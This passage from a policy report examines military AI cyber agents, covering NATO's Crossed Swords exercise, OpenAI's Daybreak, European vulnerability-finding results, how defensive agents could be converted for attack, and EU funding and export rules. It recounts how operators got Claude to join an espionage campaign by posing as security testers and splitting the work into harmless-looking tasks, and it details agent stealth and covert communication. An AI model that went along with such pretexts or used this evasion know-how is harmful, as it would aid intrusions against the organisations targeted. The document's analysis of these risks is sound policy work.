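The next exercise, from 2 to 6 November 2026, had a separate training track on AI agents for the first time, according to *ChatGPT idzie do wojska. NATO ujawnia potężną współpracę z OpenAI* (2026), a report by the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Participants built, ran and evaluated agents, using locally run models and Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving approved organisations access to AI for cyber security. OpenAI's confirmation that it supported Crossed Swords shows that Tucker was describing that exercise.

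| | Crossed Swords 2025 | Crossed Swords 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 240, from 40 countries | More than 250, from more than 40 countries |
| Models | Open models on one small server | Local models and OpenAI's Daybreak |
| Use of AI | Answering questions and drafting material for plans | Agents that carry out tasks in cyber operations |
| People's role | Ask questions, check the answers and decide | Build the agents, work alongside them and supervise |

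The change from answering questions to acting matters more than the change of supplier. A planner can discard a bad answer, but an agent with access to tools may change something on a network before anyone sees its mistake.

The accounts all describe the agents as being for "cyber operations" but don't specify their tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's description, in which participants worked alongside the agents. Spider's Web explains that an agent can use tools, work through several stages of an analysis and return to its operator with the results. This description could cover examining a suspicious file, searching a network for a way in, or many other jobs. The reports don't give success rates, the number of agents or a comparison with human teams.

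Kovacs writes that the agents were used in training for offensive operations. Peter Suciu, in an article for *The National Interest* that the Russian state outlet InoSMI translated, writes that the participants as a whole had both offensive and defensive tasks. They included cyber operators, threat hunters, forensic specialists and special operations units. At least some agents therefore probably helped to attack simulated targets. But neither writer says which team used the agents, and threat hunters and forensic specialists would have had plenty of defensive work for them.

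**What human approval the agents needed.** OpenAI and the organisers emphasised human oversight, and Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, also reports an emphasis on keeping people in charge. None of these accounts specifies which actions needed permission. An agent that finds a weakness in a simulated power company's network might have to ask before using it, might be free to continue while an operator watches and can stop it, or might finish the job and report afterwards. An organiser could describe any of these as human oversight, but only the requirement to ask guarantees that a person decides before the agent breaks in.

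Some of these details are missing because exercise organisers do not want to help future opponents prepare, and because companies' announcements are more likely to mention oversight than the details of an attack. But a reader cannot tell from the published accounts whether participants were practising with fairly independent attack agents or with assistants that waited for approval at each step.

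### What Daybreak offers an attacker

Daybreak includes functions that attackers might also want. *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced it on 12 May 2026 as an extension of Trusted Access for Cyber, which reserved certain advanced models for selected organisations. The standard Daybreak models are for general defensive work. On its product page, OpenAI also describes Daybreak Red, a specialised version for authorised vulnerability research, penetration testing, red teaming and "exploit validation", or confirming that an intruder could use a weakness.

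OpenAI's researchers used Daybreak Red to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Together, the vulnerabilities made it possible to get past one of V8's internal barriers. It is not public whether the participants in Crossed Swords had access to Daybreak Red, and knowing this would make it much easier to judge what their agents could do.

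The underlying models have also become better at long tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack called The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. If every step were equally difficult and independent of the others, the models' success rates per step would be about 98.9% and 95.1%. A small improvement at each step can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and a simulation may have no defenders who notice the intruder and respond.

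OpenAI's main safeguard is to choose its users and require that their work be authorised. Attacking a machine on a cyber range meets that requirement, because the range's owner has agreed to it. An attack on a real enemy would have a government's permission but not the target owner's. "Authorised" can therefore cover offensive training without covering the operation that the trainees are preparing for, even though the agent might carry out the same steps in both.

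The local models in the 2026 exercise had no equivalent safeguard, because no supplier could monitor or refuse a request. The same is true of Hackphyr, the Prague group's attack model. An armed force that runs such a model on its own computers therefore decides for itself what to allow.

### AI on NATO's working networks

Daybreak also has users in NATO's everyday cyber defence. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November 2026, that it works with the NATO Communications and Information Agency to give the alliance's core institutions access to advanced models. The programme's uses include reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming vulnerabilities, and developing and testing repairs.

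NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in this work, counting both the models' input and output. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI did not specify the period the figure covers. Over a 30-day month, 300 billion tokens would average about 116,000 a second.

Agents can use tokens quickly because they often reread their instructions and earlier work at each step. An agent that takes 100 steps and processes 50,000 tokens per step uses 5 million tokens on one task. At that rate, 300 billion tokens would cover 60,000 tasks, or 6,000 if each task needed ten times as many tokens. The total suggests regular use on a large scale. It does not show how many weaknesses NATO removed, as Spider's Web notes, or how much the agents did without supervision.

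NATO may not stay with OpenAI. Zorz reports that the agency's general manager, Dylan Browne, expects its experience with the models to help it control costs, compare competing products and decide what to buy. The agency therefore has practical reasons to measure performance, but less reason to publish the results.

Daybreak helps staff search for vulnerabilities before an intruder arrives, which differs from what IST-152 had planned for an isolated vehicle or drone. The alliance has therefore first adopted AI for a job that its own researchers had left out of their design, and where people are available to check the results.

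### Vulnerability finding by European agencies

European cyber security agencies have published more specific results than NATO has. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes are available for all four. ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that protects the institutions' networks, also checked 27 software projects with advanced models from several companies. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible problems and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84.

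The 95% result is encouraging because false reports waste maintainers' time and can lead them to ignore real ones. However, it applies to the 88 problems that the maintainers assessed and may not hold for everything the models flagged. It also does not show how many vulnerabilities the models missed. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave no separate rate for its own models and credited the results to a combination of AI and human expertise. If experts removed weak findings before sending the rest to the maintainers, the 95% partly reflects their screening.

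Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026) relays a report that the review tested source code, not running applications. An intruder may be unable to exploit a real flaw in source code because another part of the running system prevents access to it. The number of confirmed flaws is therefore probably higher than the number an intruder could use to get in.

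Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS, the operating system for a widely used brand of network equipment. Its researchers directed the work, tested the findings on real systems and coordinated with the manufacturer. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen.

Attackers were already using some of the six weaknesses, according to Spider's Web, so at least part of this research was catching up with them. Defence and attack also differ little at this stage. CERT Polska reported what it found so that MikroTik could fix it, but an intelligence service could have run the same search with the same model, kept the results secret and used them until somebody else reported them.

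### Questions that NATO has left open

When Allied Command Transformation answered companies' questions in March 2026, its reply about offensive doctrine referred to AJP-3.20, a document from 2020. Companies would have to work out for themselves what that document meant for an AI agent.

ACT also put off deciding what defensive software may do once it loses contact with its human supervisor. Waiting may be sensible, since suitable limits depend on what the software can do and how well it performs. But a company has to decide early whether an agent that loses contact will stop, continue with a short list of approved actions or choose freely. Changing this later could mean redesigning and retesting much of the agent. If ACT sets the limits only after choosing a supplier, the supplier's design may influence them more than military or legal advice does.

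The emphasis on human oversight at Crossed Swords does not fill this gap. The participants in Tallinn worked alongside their agents, so they could approve or stop an action. If a ship's radio link were jammed, a distant supervisor could do neither. An agent running on a local model could keep working, but ACT has not yet decided what such an agent would be allowed to do.

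## Which parts of a defence agent would serve an attacker

ACT has yet to set limits for an agent that loses contact with its supervisor, and how much those limits matter depends on what the agent could do without them. An AICA's methods for hiding and for contacting other agents would serve an intruder with few changes, but its stored knowledge of the system it guards would help only someone attacking that system. Most other parts fall between these two. Even a part that is easy to convert may be of little use to attackers if they can get the same thing elsewhere.

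### Nine parts compared

The table covers nine parts of the design by Kott and colleagues.

| Part | Defensive use | Offensive counterpart | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Read logs, files and traffic to find an intruder | Survey a captured machine and watch for defenders | Work with fewer privileges and without the owner's data feeds |
| World model | Describe the owner's system and likely threats | Describe the target and its defences | Replace nearly all the contents, mostly during the intrusion |
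| Planning | Find actions that lead back to a healthy state | Find actions that lead to a target | New goals, new actions and new predictions of their results |
| Stealth | Hide from malware on the same machine | Hide from security software and analysts | Testing against different observers; a new hiding place |
| Deception | Mislead an intruder with fake files and services | Pass as a legitimate user; mislead investigators | New content for a different audience |
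| Self-propagation | Replace a damaged agent on a friendly device | Spread through the target's network | A way onto machines that have not agreed to host it |
| Learning | Improve responses to malware | Improve intrusions | New rewards and new experience |
| Coordination | Share warnings and divide tasks | Divide the work of an intrusion and hide the contact | Little beyond the content of the messages |
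| Set of actions | Restore, isolate, delete, set decoys | Gain access, collect data, disrupt | Replace most of it; deletion and shutdown could stay |

Covert communication is probably the part an attacker could reuse with the least work. In the 28-second scenario, Blue-17 splits its messages into pieces and blends them into ordinary traffic, and its command node keeps changing address so that Red-35 cannot find it. Malware has to hide its contact with its operators for much the same reason.

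The agent's way of hiding on the machine itself would be harder for an attacker to reuse. In the scenario, the agent should run outside the operating system it protects, where malware inside that system cannot see it. An owner can arrange this before a mission, but an intruder would first have to take control of the machine at that deeper level, which is itself a difficult attack.

The planner's search method could serve either side, but attackers can already find such methods in textbooks. The valuable part is W(s, a), the function that predicts the result of taking action a in state s. An AICA's version describes its owner's equipment, while an attacker would need one that describes the target's network and predicts how its defenders would react.

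Learning has a similar problem. Appendix C of the AICA design, by Alessandro Guarino and two colleagues, sketches AGENTX, a small agent that runs decoy servers on a cloud platform. It learns from this reward:

R = a × (attacks on decoys ÷ attacks on real servers) + b × (resources freed ÷ total resources) + c × (justified calls for help ÷ false alarms)

The weights a, b and c set the importance of each term. A developer who wanted to turn the agent into an intruder would reverse the first term, because an intruder should avoid decoys. The developer could keep the second, since heavy use of a machine attracts attention, but the third has no obvious counterpart in an attack. The learning method would still work, but most of what AGENTX had learned would be wrong for the new task.

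Some deception techniques need no conversion to serve an attacker. Appendix E, by Jinpeng Wei and two colleagues, describes a system that analyses captured malware and then uses it to mislead its owner. In one example, the malware uses a hijacked computer to earn bitcoin. The defender finds the owner's account with the mining pool, a service that shares out such work, and submits wrong results in the owner's name until the pool bans the account. The purpose is defensive, but the action affects an outsider's service and an account that the defender has no authority to use. Under NATO's test of location, it would count as outside the alliance's own networks.

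An enemy who took over a working AICA could also wreck its host without changing any code, because the agent can already delete files, stop services and manage accounts. These actions do not help anyone reach other systems.

### What the agent gets from its owner

An AICA starts with access to the system, knowledge of it and extensive privileges, all of which an attacker has to obtain. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a state-linked group used the American company's AI model, Claude, against about 30 organisations. Three of the campaign's six phases consisted of surveying the targets, finding and testing weaknesses, and collecting passwords to move between machines. When installing an AICA, its owner gives it the equivalent of what those three phases obtained.

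An attacker would need a stolen password, an unrepaired flaw or a deceived user to get the agent running on an enemy's computer. Blue-23's device accepts a copy of Blue-17 only because its owner has set it up to host such agents. The enemy's computer has no hosting software and would have no reason to accept Blue-17's credentials.

**Knowledge of the target.** An AICA's owner can tell it which machines matter, what normal behaviour looks like and where the other agents are. An intruder has to work this out while avoiding notice, and will get some of it wrong.

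**Privileges.** An AICA acts as an administrator on its host. AGENTX has even more control, because it runs in the software that manages all the platform's virtual machines and has a small helper program on each. An intruder usually has to gain that kind of control during the attack.

A developer could add the attack abilities that a defence agent lacks, but most of the work would be building an attack tool. FOI's Lore, which could start from an ordinary user account, had about 6,000 possible actions. An AICA's planner would contribute little to a system like that.

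### How purpose limits an agent

Appendix B, by Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar, considers how an agent's purpose affects its capabilities. Their scale runs from programs with preset responses to systems that plan and learn. Purpose determines which functions an agent needs, while its operating conditions limit how capable it can be. Thomas and Drašar discuss mobility, lethality, criticality, connectivity, computing power and standardisation.

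An agent in a building has the fewest restrictions. On a vehicle or missile, it has less power and space, and its connection may fail. Thomas and Drašar question whether an agent that needs a stable link to make fast or reliable decisions is worth the extra training and certification on a platform that often loses contact.

These restrictions apply to attackers too, though often less severely. Someone breaking into an office network can run a large model in a distant data centre. But an agent attacking a military system with no outside connection would have to fit entirely on the target and use little enough processing power to escape notice. An AICA on a drone has similar limits, so research on small, isolated agents would be most useful to an attacker with this kind of target.

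Attackers and defenders differ more in their safety requirements. For systems that can kill, Thomas and Drašar propose tighter scrutiny, with a human making the final decision or a physical barrier between the agent and the weapons. For critical systems, they suggest extensive testing or several versions of the agent that vote on each action. If three independent versions each choose wrongly 10% of the time, a majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time, but the platform needs three times the computing power. A criminal who does not care about damage to the victim can leave out these safeguards, but a government that wants to disable one system without harming a nearby hospital still needs them.

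Thomas and Drašar also expect standard classes of agent, based on capabilities and requirements, so that buyers need not assess each agent from scratch for every use. Neither the classes nor the other factors take account of whose system the agent acts on, so a defensive agent and an offensive one could belong to the same class.

### Five channels of transfer

A defence project could contribute to attack through its code, its trained models, its training environments, the people and firms involved, or its doctrine (the concepts and rules for using agents). The table distinguishes what could transfer from what has transferred, and rates the public evidence that transfer has occurred.

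| Channel | What could transfer | What has transferred | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Automated attackers, planners and software for managing agents | Security-testing tools, into criminal and state attacks | Strong, for civilian tools |
| Trained models | Language models; small defence policies after retraining | Language models, into espionage and data theft | Strong for language models, weak for small policies |
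| Training environments | Simulators and ranges in which attackers can practise | Research environments, into training for attack agents and people | Moderate for training, weak for real attacks |
| People and firms | Skills, contacts and contracts | Staff and suppliers who work on both sides | Moderate: the overlap is public but its results mostly are not |
| Doctrine | Rules on human approval and on acting without contact | Wording from defence funding, into calls on wider cyber operations | Weak |

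The best-documented case of attackers reusing code is ARTEX, an open-source framework that connects a language model to hacking tools and turns plain-language goals into commands. Its developer released it in July 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that malicious use had begun by August. The attacks included thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

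The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October and denied responsibility for the crimes (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*), but copies were already in circulation. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

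ARTEX is a civilian tool that did not come from NATO or EDF research. It is also an automated attacker, so it is better evidence of what could happen to a published red agent than to a blue one.

**Trained models.** A language model used for defence can also be used for attack without retraining, as Claude was in the espionage campaign. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* also cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive operations. Anthropic had given software companies access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws. A small policy trained to defend a simulated network differs because it can output only defensive actions.

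**Training environments.** A simulator that can already train both attackers and defenders needs little or no conversion for offensive use. The Prague group's Hackphyr learned to attack in NetSecGame, and people practise offensive operations on the cyber range at the Crossed Swords exercise. After training an agent in simulation, a developer still has to make each action work on a real machine.

The same organisations appear to work on both cyber defence and attack, though it is much harder to observe what their staff carry from one to the other. OpenAI, which supplies AI for NATO's network defence, is also one of eight companies whose agreements with the Pentagon cover classified systems. Just Security describes a presidential memorandum from summer 2026 that would let approved American companies carry out cyber operations, under government control, against foreign criminal groups. In Britain,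 the signals intelligence agency GCHQ drew up the plan for a national cyber-defence system, according to Computer Weekly.

**Doctrine.** The EDF's 2025 call on military cyberspace operations reused its earlier wording on automating "larger parts" of incident management. This is the clearest public sign of an idea moving from defence to wider military operations. The espionage group's use of human approval at important steps resembles the oversight that NATO describes, but it is not evidence of borrowing, because anyone with an unreliable agent would want to check its work.

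### The case that transfer matters

A defence agent would be most useful to an attacker for abilities that current attack tools lack, such as stealth. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds that frameworks like ARTEX are noisy and easy to detect (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC warns that this may change if later frameworks prioritise stealth. IST-152 wanted an agent that could work unnoticed on a machine that an enemy was watching. If such an agent were built, it could provide some of the stealth that these frameworks lack.

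A defence agent's ability to work alone would also help an attacker. ARTEX relies on an outside model, which normally requires a connection. If a company runs that model, it may notice the attack and close the accounts, as Anthropic did in 2025. A "frugal" agent like the one Thales is developing for aircraft could run without a supplier or a connection. An attacker could use a similar agent inside an isolated military network, where a model in a data centre would be out of reach.

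Software for managing agents could also help an attacker. The group in the 2025 campaign used mostly ordinary open-source tools, and its own development work went into connecting them to Claude and tracking the results. AIDA's management core will perform some of the same functions, including deploying and monitoring agents. A country with little offensive capability would gain more from such software than Britain or the United States would.

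A defence agent converted for attack could also be dangerous because it worked badly. Dotterer, Hauptman and colleagues argue in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2025) that the technical weaknesses of such agents, operators' lack of trust in them, poor governance and the risk of escalation reinforce one another. If an agent confuses friendly and hostile software on its owner's network, the owner may be able to repair the damage. The same mistake on a network in another country could disable an uninvolved company and look deliberate.

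### The case that transfer adds little

A trained defence agent may be useless to an attacker because it would be running outside the environment it was built for. Guarino and colleagues warn in Appendix C that such an agent may be "useless, or not even an agent at all". Results from ARCD are more promising for reuse, since some agents could defend a larger network than the one they had trained on. But those agents stayed in the same simulator and kept defending, whereas an attacker would have to change the environment, the actions and the goal all at once.

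States that want to attack also have better sources of capability than a defence agent. Several, including Britain and the Netherlands, already have offensive programmes with people who know how to break into systems, and probably with tools and information about particular targets. A defence agent might give them an occasional component or idea, but hardly a new capability.

Most importantly, attackers can already use general-purpose AI models. In the campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as exploiting a weakness, using stolen passwords and deciding what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

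The operators got Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. This claim of defensive work helped to disguise the attack, and Claude had no reliable way to check it. The operators also split the campaign into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

Only a handful of the campaign's intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's estimate, and Anthropic could see only the activity on its own service.

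Later cases suggest that this was not an isolated event. Just Security describes a month-long operation, begun in December 2025, in which Claude helped attackers steal large amounts of data from Mexican government agencies. In 2026 Taiwan reported an AI-assisted attack on government systems and suspected groups linked to China. According to the NCSC, AI-assisted attacks rose markedly from September 2026, although they exploited familiar weaknesses. The FBI noted in December that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools.

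The models have improved quickly in controlled tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ranges and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had completed an easier range in most of its attempts, never solved Zero Energy.

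KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | – |

The range was smaller than most company networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though no passwords. The results show that the models can find and follow a complicated route through a well-secured network, but not that they can do so unnoticed, because the range had no security team watching for intruders. The NCSC expects that defenders could detect such attacks if they were watching and responded in time.

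Military development is slow compared with this progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If that continued for AIDA's 42 months, the length would grow almost 500-fold. At AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it would grow 38-fold. Neither trend is certain to last, but public models may well overtake much of AIDA's planning software before the project delivers it.

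A criminal who can buy an attempt for a few hundred dollars would gain little from a converted AICA. There is more reason for concern about a state that wants to operate quietly inside an isolated network, because neither the espionage campaign nor Zero Energy tested the ability to do so.

### Why defenders cannot use AI as attackers do

Attackers may also find it easier than defenders to use AI. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues this in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

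*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's argument that automated tools work well when they get a clear signal of success. An attacker's program gets such a signal when, for example, malware contacts its operator. A defender often has no equivalent, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an undetected intruder.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers, because a failed attack may have no effect, while a bad repair or firewall rule can stop the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it. He suggests that organisations judge the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and start with low-risk jobs such as summarising intelligence for analysts.

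FOI's tests with Lore support him, since automated defenders sometimes did more harm than the attack, and the best had learned mostly to wait. An attacker who converted such an agent could remove much of this caution, along with the penalties for disruption and the checks on side effects. Turning an attack agent into a safe defender would require adding all three.

The contrast is weaker for some kinds of attack. A spy who wants to stay in a network for a year loses a lot if a careless action reveals the intrusion. Claude's false reports show that an attacking model can be wrong about whether it succeeded, although the operators could try a doubtful password themselves. A government may need to limit damage outside its target for legal and political reasons.

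Chismon's argument also applies less to looking for flaws in software, an important defensive job that suits AI for the same reasons attack does. A defender can search a copy of the software, where a mistake disrupts nobody, and a test that triggers a flaw gives a clear signal of success.

### Whether vulnerability finding is now the most transferable capability

IST-152 left finding vulnerabilities out of the AICA's purpose, but this task has become central to newer defensive programmes. Britain's planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Red and blue agents would work together, potentially without human intervention. NATO also uses OpenAI's models to confirm vulnerabilities.

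Finding security flaws needs the least conversion of all the capabilities discussed here. An AICA's planner would need new goals and actions before it could serve an attacker, but a report of a serious flaw is already useful to both sides. If the target uses the flawed product, the flaw can also give an attacker a way in, which is part of what a defence agent lacks for attack.

The scale of vulnerability discovery has grown as well. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of them decades old. The company gave selected software makers access to the model so that they could fix them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, according to the NCSC's chief executive,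 Richard Horne, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. As of early November 2026, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Finding a known weakness that somebody has forgotten to fix is currently more useful to most attackers than discovering a new one. A new flaw may be impossible to reach in a running system, and it loses most of its value once users install a fix. Attackers often do not need one. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that ARTEX and similar tools were exploiting. When models from several American companies reached real systems during security tests in 2026, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

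Vulnerability finding is probably the most transferable capability in defensive AI, but most attacks do not yet depend on it. The concern that it could serve an attacker applies much more to general-purpose models and programmes such as Cyber Shield than to the AICA, which was never meant to find vulnerabilities.

Whether the defender benefits depends mainly on timing. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on day 0, the manufacturer issues a patch on day 30 and the last users install it on day 60. An attacker who finds the same flaw on day 10 with a similar model has 50 days to use it against the slowest users. Finding flaws faster does not shorten that period unless patching also speeds up. The NCSC has warned that searching for flaws could make an organisation less secure if the organisation cannot manage its findings, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect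 software vulnerabilities*.

Restricting the best models to defenders can delay attackers' search for flaws. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the estimate did not show whether open models would match more recent advances as quickly. The NCSC still expects them to reach the level of the Zero Energy results during 2027. Defenders with early access would then have only months to find the flaws and get the repairs installed.

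## The rules that separate defensive from offensive work

OpenAI and Anthropic make their own decisions when they reserve a model for approved defenders. Governments and international bodies also have rules on what the EU may fund, what firms may export, how armed forces should use AI and what one state may do to computers in another. Most of these rules apply at a particular moment, such as when a grant is awarded or a product is sold abroad. They might never apply to a defence ministry that converted its own agent for attack, if it did the work at home and kept the agent for its own use.

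### Funding conditions

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which sets the conditions for EDF grants, bars funding for the development of products that international law prohibits. This rule has little effect on cyber agents, because no treaty bans offensive cyber software as such. A new treaty could change that, since a recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* makes eligibility subject to developments in international law.

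The Fund also cannot pay to develop "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets "when carrying out strikes against humans". Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls the Regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

Few cyber agents would meet this description. An agent that wiped the computers of an enemy headquarters would not be lethal or strike people. One that cut the power to a hospital might kill patients, but lawyers could dispute whether that was a strike against them. The clearest case would be an agent that took over an armed drone and fired its weapons at soldiers. Even then, the exclusion applies only if the design leaves no possibility of meaningful human control. A developer could cite a stop button as evidence of such control, although a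 supervisor could not use it if the link were jammed.

The exclusion reflects a political argument over lethal autonomous weapons. According to the law firm CMS, the European Parliament and Austria are among those calling for strict limits on them. The Regulation has no similar exclusion for offensive cyber software, so a proposal for a cyber weapon would not be ineligible just because it was offensive. The Regulation's list of fields includes both "cyber defence and cybersecurity" and "engagement and effectors", so the Fund can pay to develop weapons, though not to produce or use them.

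**Ethics screening** is broader. Before the Commission signs a grant, the consortium assesses the ethics of its own proposal. The Commission screens this self-assessment with independent experts, including specialists in defence ethics, and can order a fuller assessment. It can add conditions to the grant agreement and must reject a proposal it considers ethically unacceptable.

The screening could stop a consortium that described an unacceptable use, or expose one that left an obvious use unexplained. But the experts judge a plan for software that does not yet exist, so they would not find out from the screening if a ministry converted the finished agent for attack several years later.

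The rules on results do little to fill that gap. After a research project, governments in the programme can obtain a special report on its findings, tests and potential defence applications. They may use the report only for purposes connected with their armed, security or intelligence forces. Those terms would arguably allow an intelligence service to use it to design an intrusion tool.

The EU does not own the results of a development project such as AIDA. For a prototype, the consortium must show that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology in a coordinated way, so the EU funds it expecting ministries to take it over. Recipients must notify the Commission before they transfer ownership of results to a country outside the programme, and must repay the grant if the transfer harms the EU's security interests. These rules limit who may own an agent but do not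 restrict how the owner uses it. The Regulation leaves export decisions to the member states.

### What the export lists cover

Exporters need a licence to send listed items out of the EU. This includes sending files over the internet, according to the recitals of the EU's dual-use Regulation, 2021/821 (European Union, 2021). The dual-use list covers items with both civilian and military uses, while the Common Military List covers military equipment and software. The dual-use list classifies cyber tools mainly by what they do, and the military list mainly by what they are for.

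*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) contains the version of the EU dual-use list that took effect in November 2025. AEB's *Check your material master* reports that an update took effect on 20 November 2026. The 2025 version defines "intrusion software" as software made to escape monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's built-in protections. The software must also extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

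These entries control systems and software specially designed or modified to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They do not control intrusion software itself, as the Council of the EU confirms in its October 2024 guidelines for exporters. A company would need a licence to export a console that directs attack agents, but not, under these entries, to export the agents alone.

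If a company adapted AIDA's management core to run attack agents, for example, the core would need such a licence.

The list has exemptions for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it, and for "cyber incident response", which it defines as exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it. Despite its name, the second exemption does not cover a defence agent deleting malware, because that is not an exchange of information. Both exemptions apply only to technology, such as designs and know-how. A Dutch analyst can explain a piece of malware to a foreign response team without a licence, but cannot use the exemption to send the team a console for running attacks.

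The dual-use controls have a much wider exemption for published software, which covers any software that anyone may pass on without restriction. FOI might need a licence to send Lore's closed code to one laboratory outside the EU, but under this list it could publish the same code worldwide without one. The exemption protects open research, but it also removes the control from tools once anyone can get them, which is when they are easiest to misuse.

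Basic scientific research is also exempt if it has no specific practical aim. This exemption would cover a general theory of how attackers and defenders learn, but probably not the design of a prototype for warships. The European Commission (2021) has published non-binding guidance to help researchers make such distinctions.

The dual-use Regulation also has a catch-all control for unlisted surveillance products that could contribute to repression or to serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, suggests that it might cover "dual-intent" tools such as vulnerability scanners, which help organisations test their own security but can also help attackers. The Council's narrower guidelines limit the control to products specially designed for covert surveillance of people and generally exclude commercial network security. The catch-all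 could cover an agent converted to spy on dissidents, but would not cover one converted to switch off a radar.

Entry ML21.b.5 of the EU's military list covers software "specially designed or modified for the conduct of military offensive cyber operations". The law firm Baker McKenzie dates the entry to the list that the Council of the EU adopted in February 2020, and the Council's November 2025 text has the same wording. The Council adopted a further update on 23 February 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on European law.

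A note to the entry includes software designed to destroy, damage, degrade or disrupt military systems, along with the reconnaissance and command software that supports it. Another note exempts vulnerability disclosure and incident response, but only for non-military defence, so a military defence agent has no express exemption.

Read literally, the first note could cover an agent that only deletes malware. The note includes software designed to destroy other software on the military list, and an enemy's military malware is on that list because it was made for offensive operations. The better reading is that the note gives examples of offensive operations, and cleaning one's own computer is not one. But the text does not settle the point, so an exporter would have to rely on that interpretation.

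### One agent under both lists

Suppose a company in the EU builds an agent to protect a frigate's command system. The agent isolates machines, deletes malware and hides from any malware present. It can act only on machines on the navy's list. Somebody later converts it for attack by removing the list and adding tools to break into an opposing fleet's network, hide from the fleet's security software and shut down its radar displays.

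| Situation | Dual-use list | Military list | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells the defensive version outside the EU | Probably not intrusion software, because it does not hide from security tools | Not under the offensive entry, but possibly under entries for command systems or for operating warships | May need a licence as ordinary military software |
| The company sells the converted version outside the EU | The agent is probably intrusion software, and its control console is a listed item | Under the offensive entry | Needs a licence, and the authorities know what it is for |
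| The home navy converts its own copy | No export | No export | No licence and no notice to anyone |
| A foreign navy converts its copy without help | No new export from the EU | No new export from the EU | Only the terms of the original sale apply |

The first row depends on how the authorities read "monitoring tools". The dual-use list describes them as software or devices that monitor a machine's behaviour or processes, which can also be true of malware. But all the list's examples are security products, such as antivirus programs and firewalls. A developer could make a good case that an agent that hides from malware but stays visible to its owner falls outside the definition.

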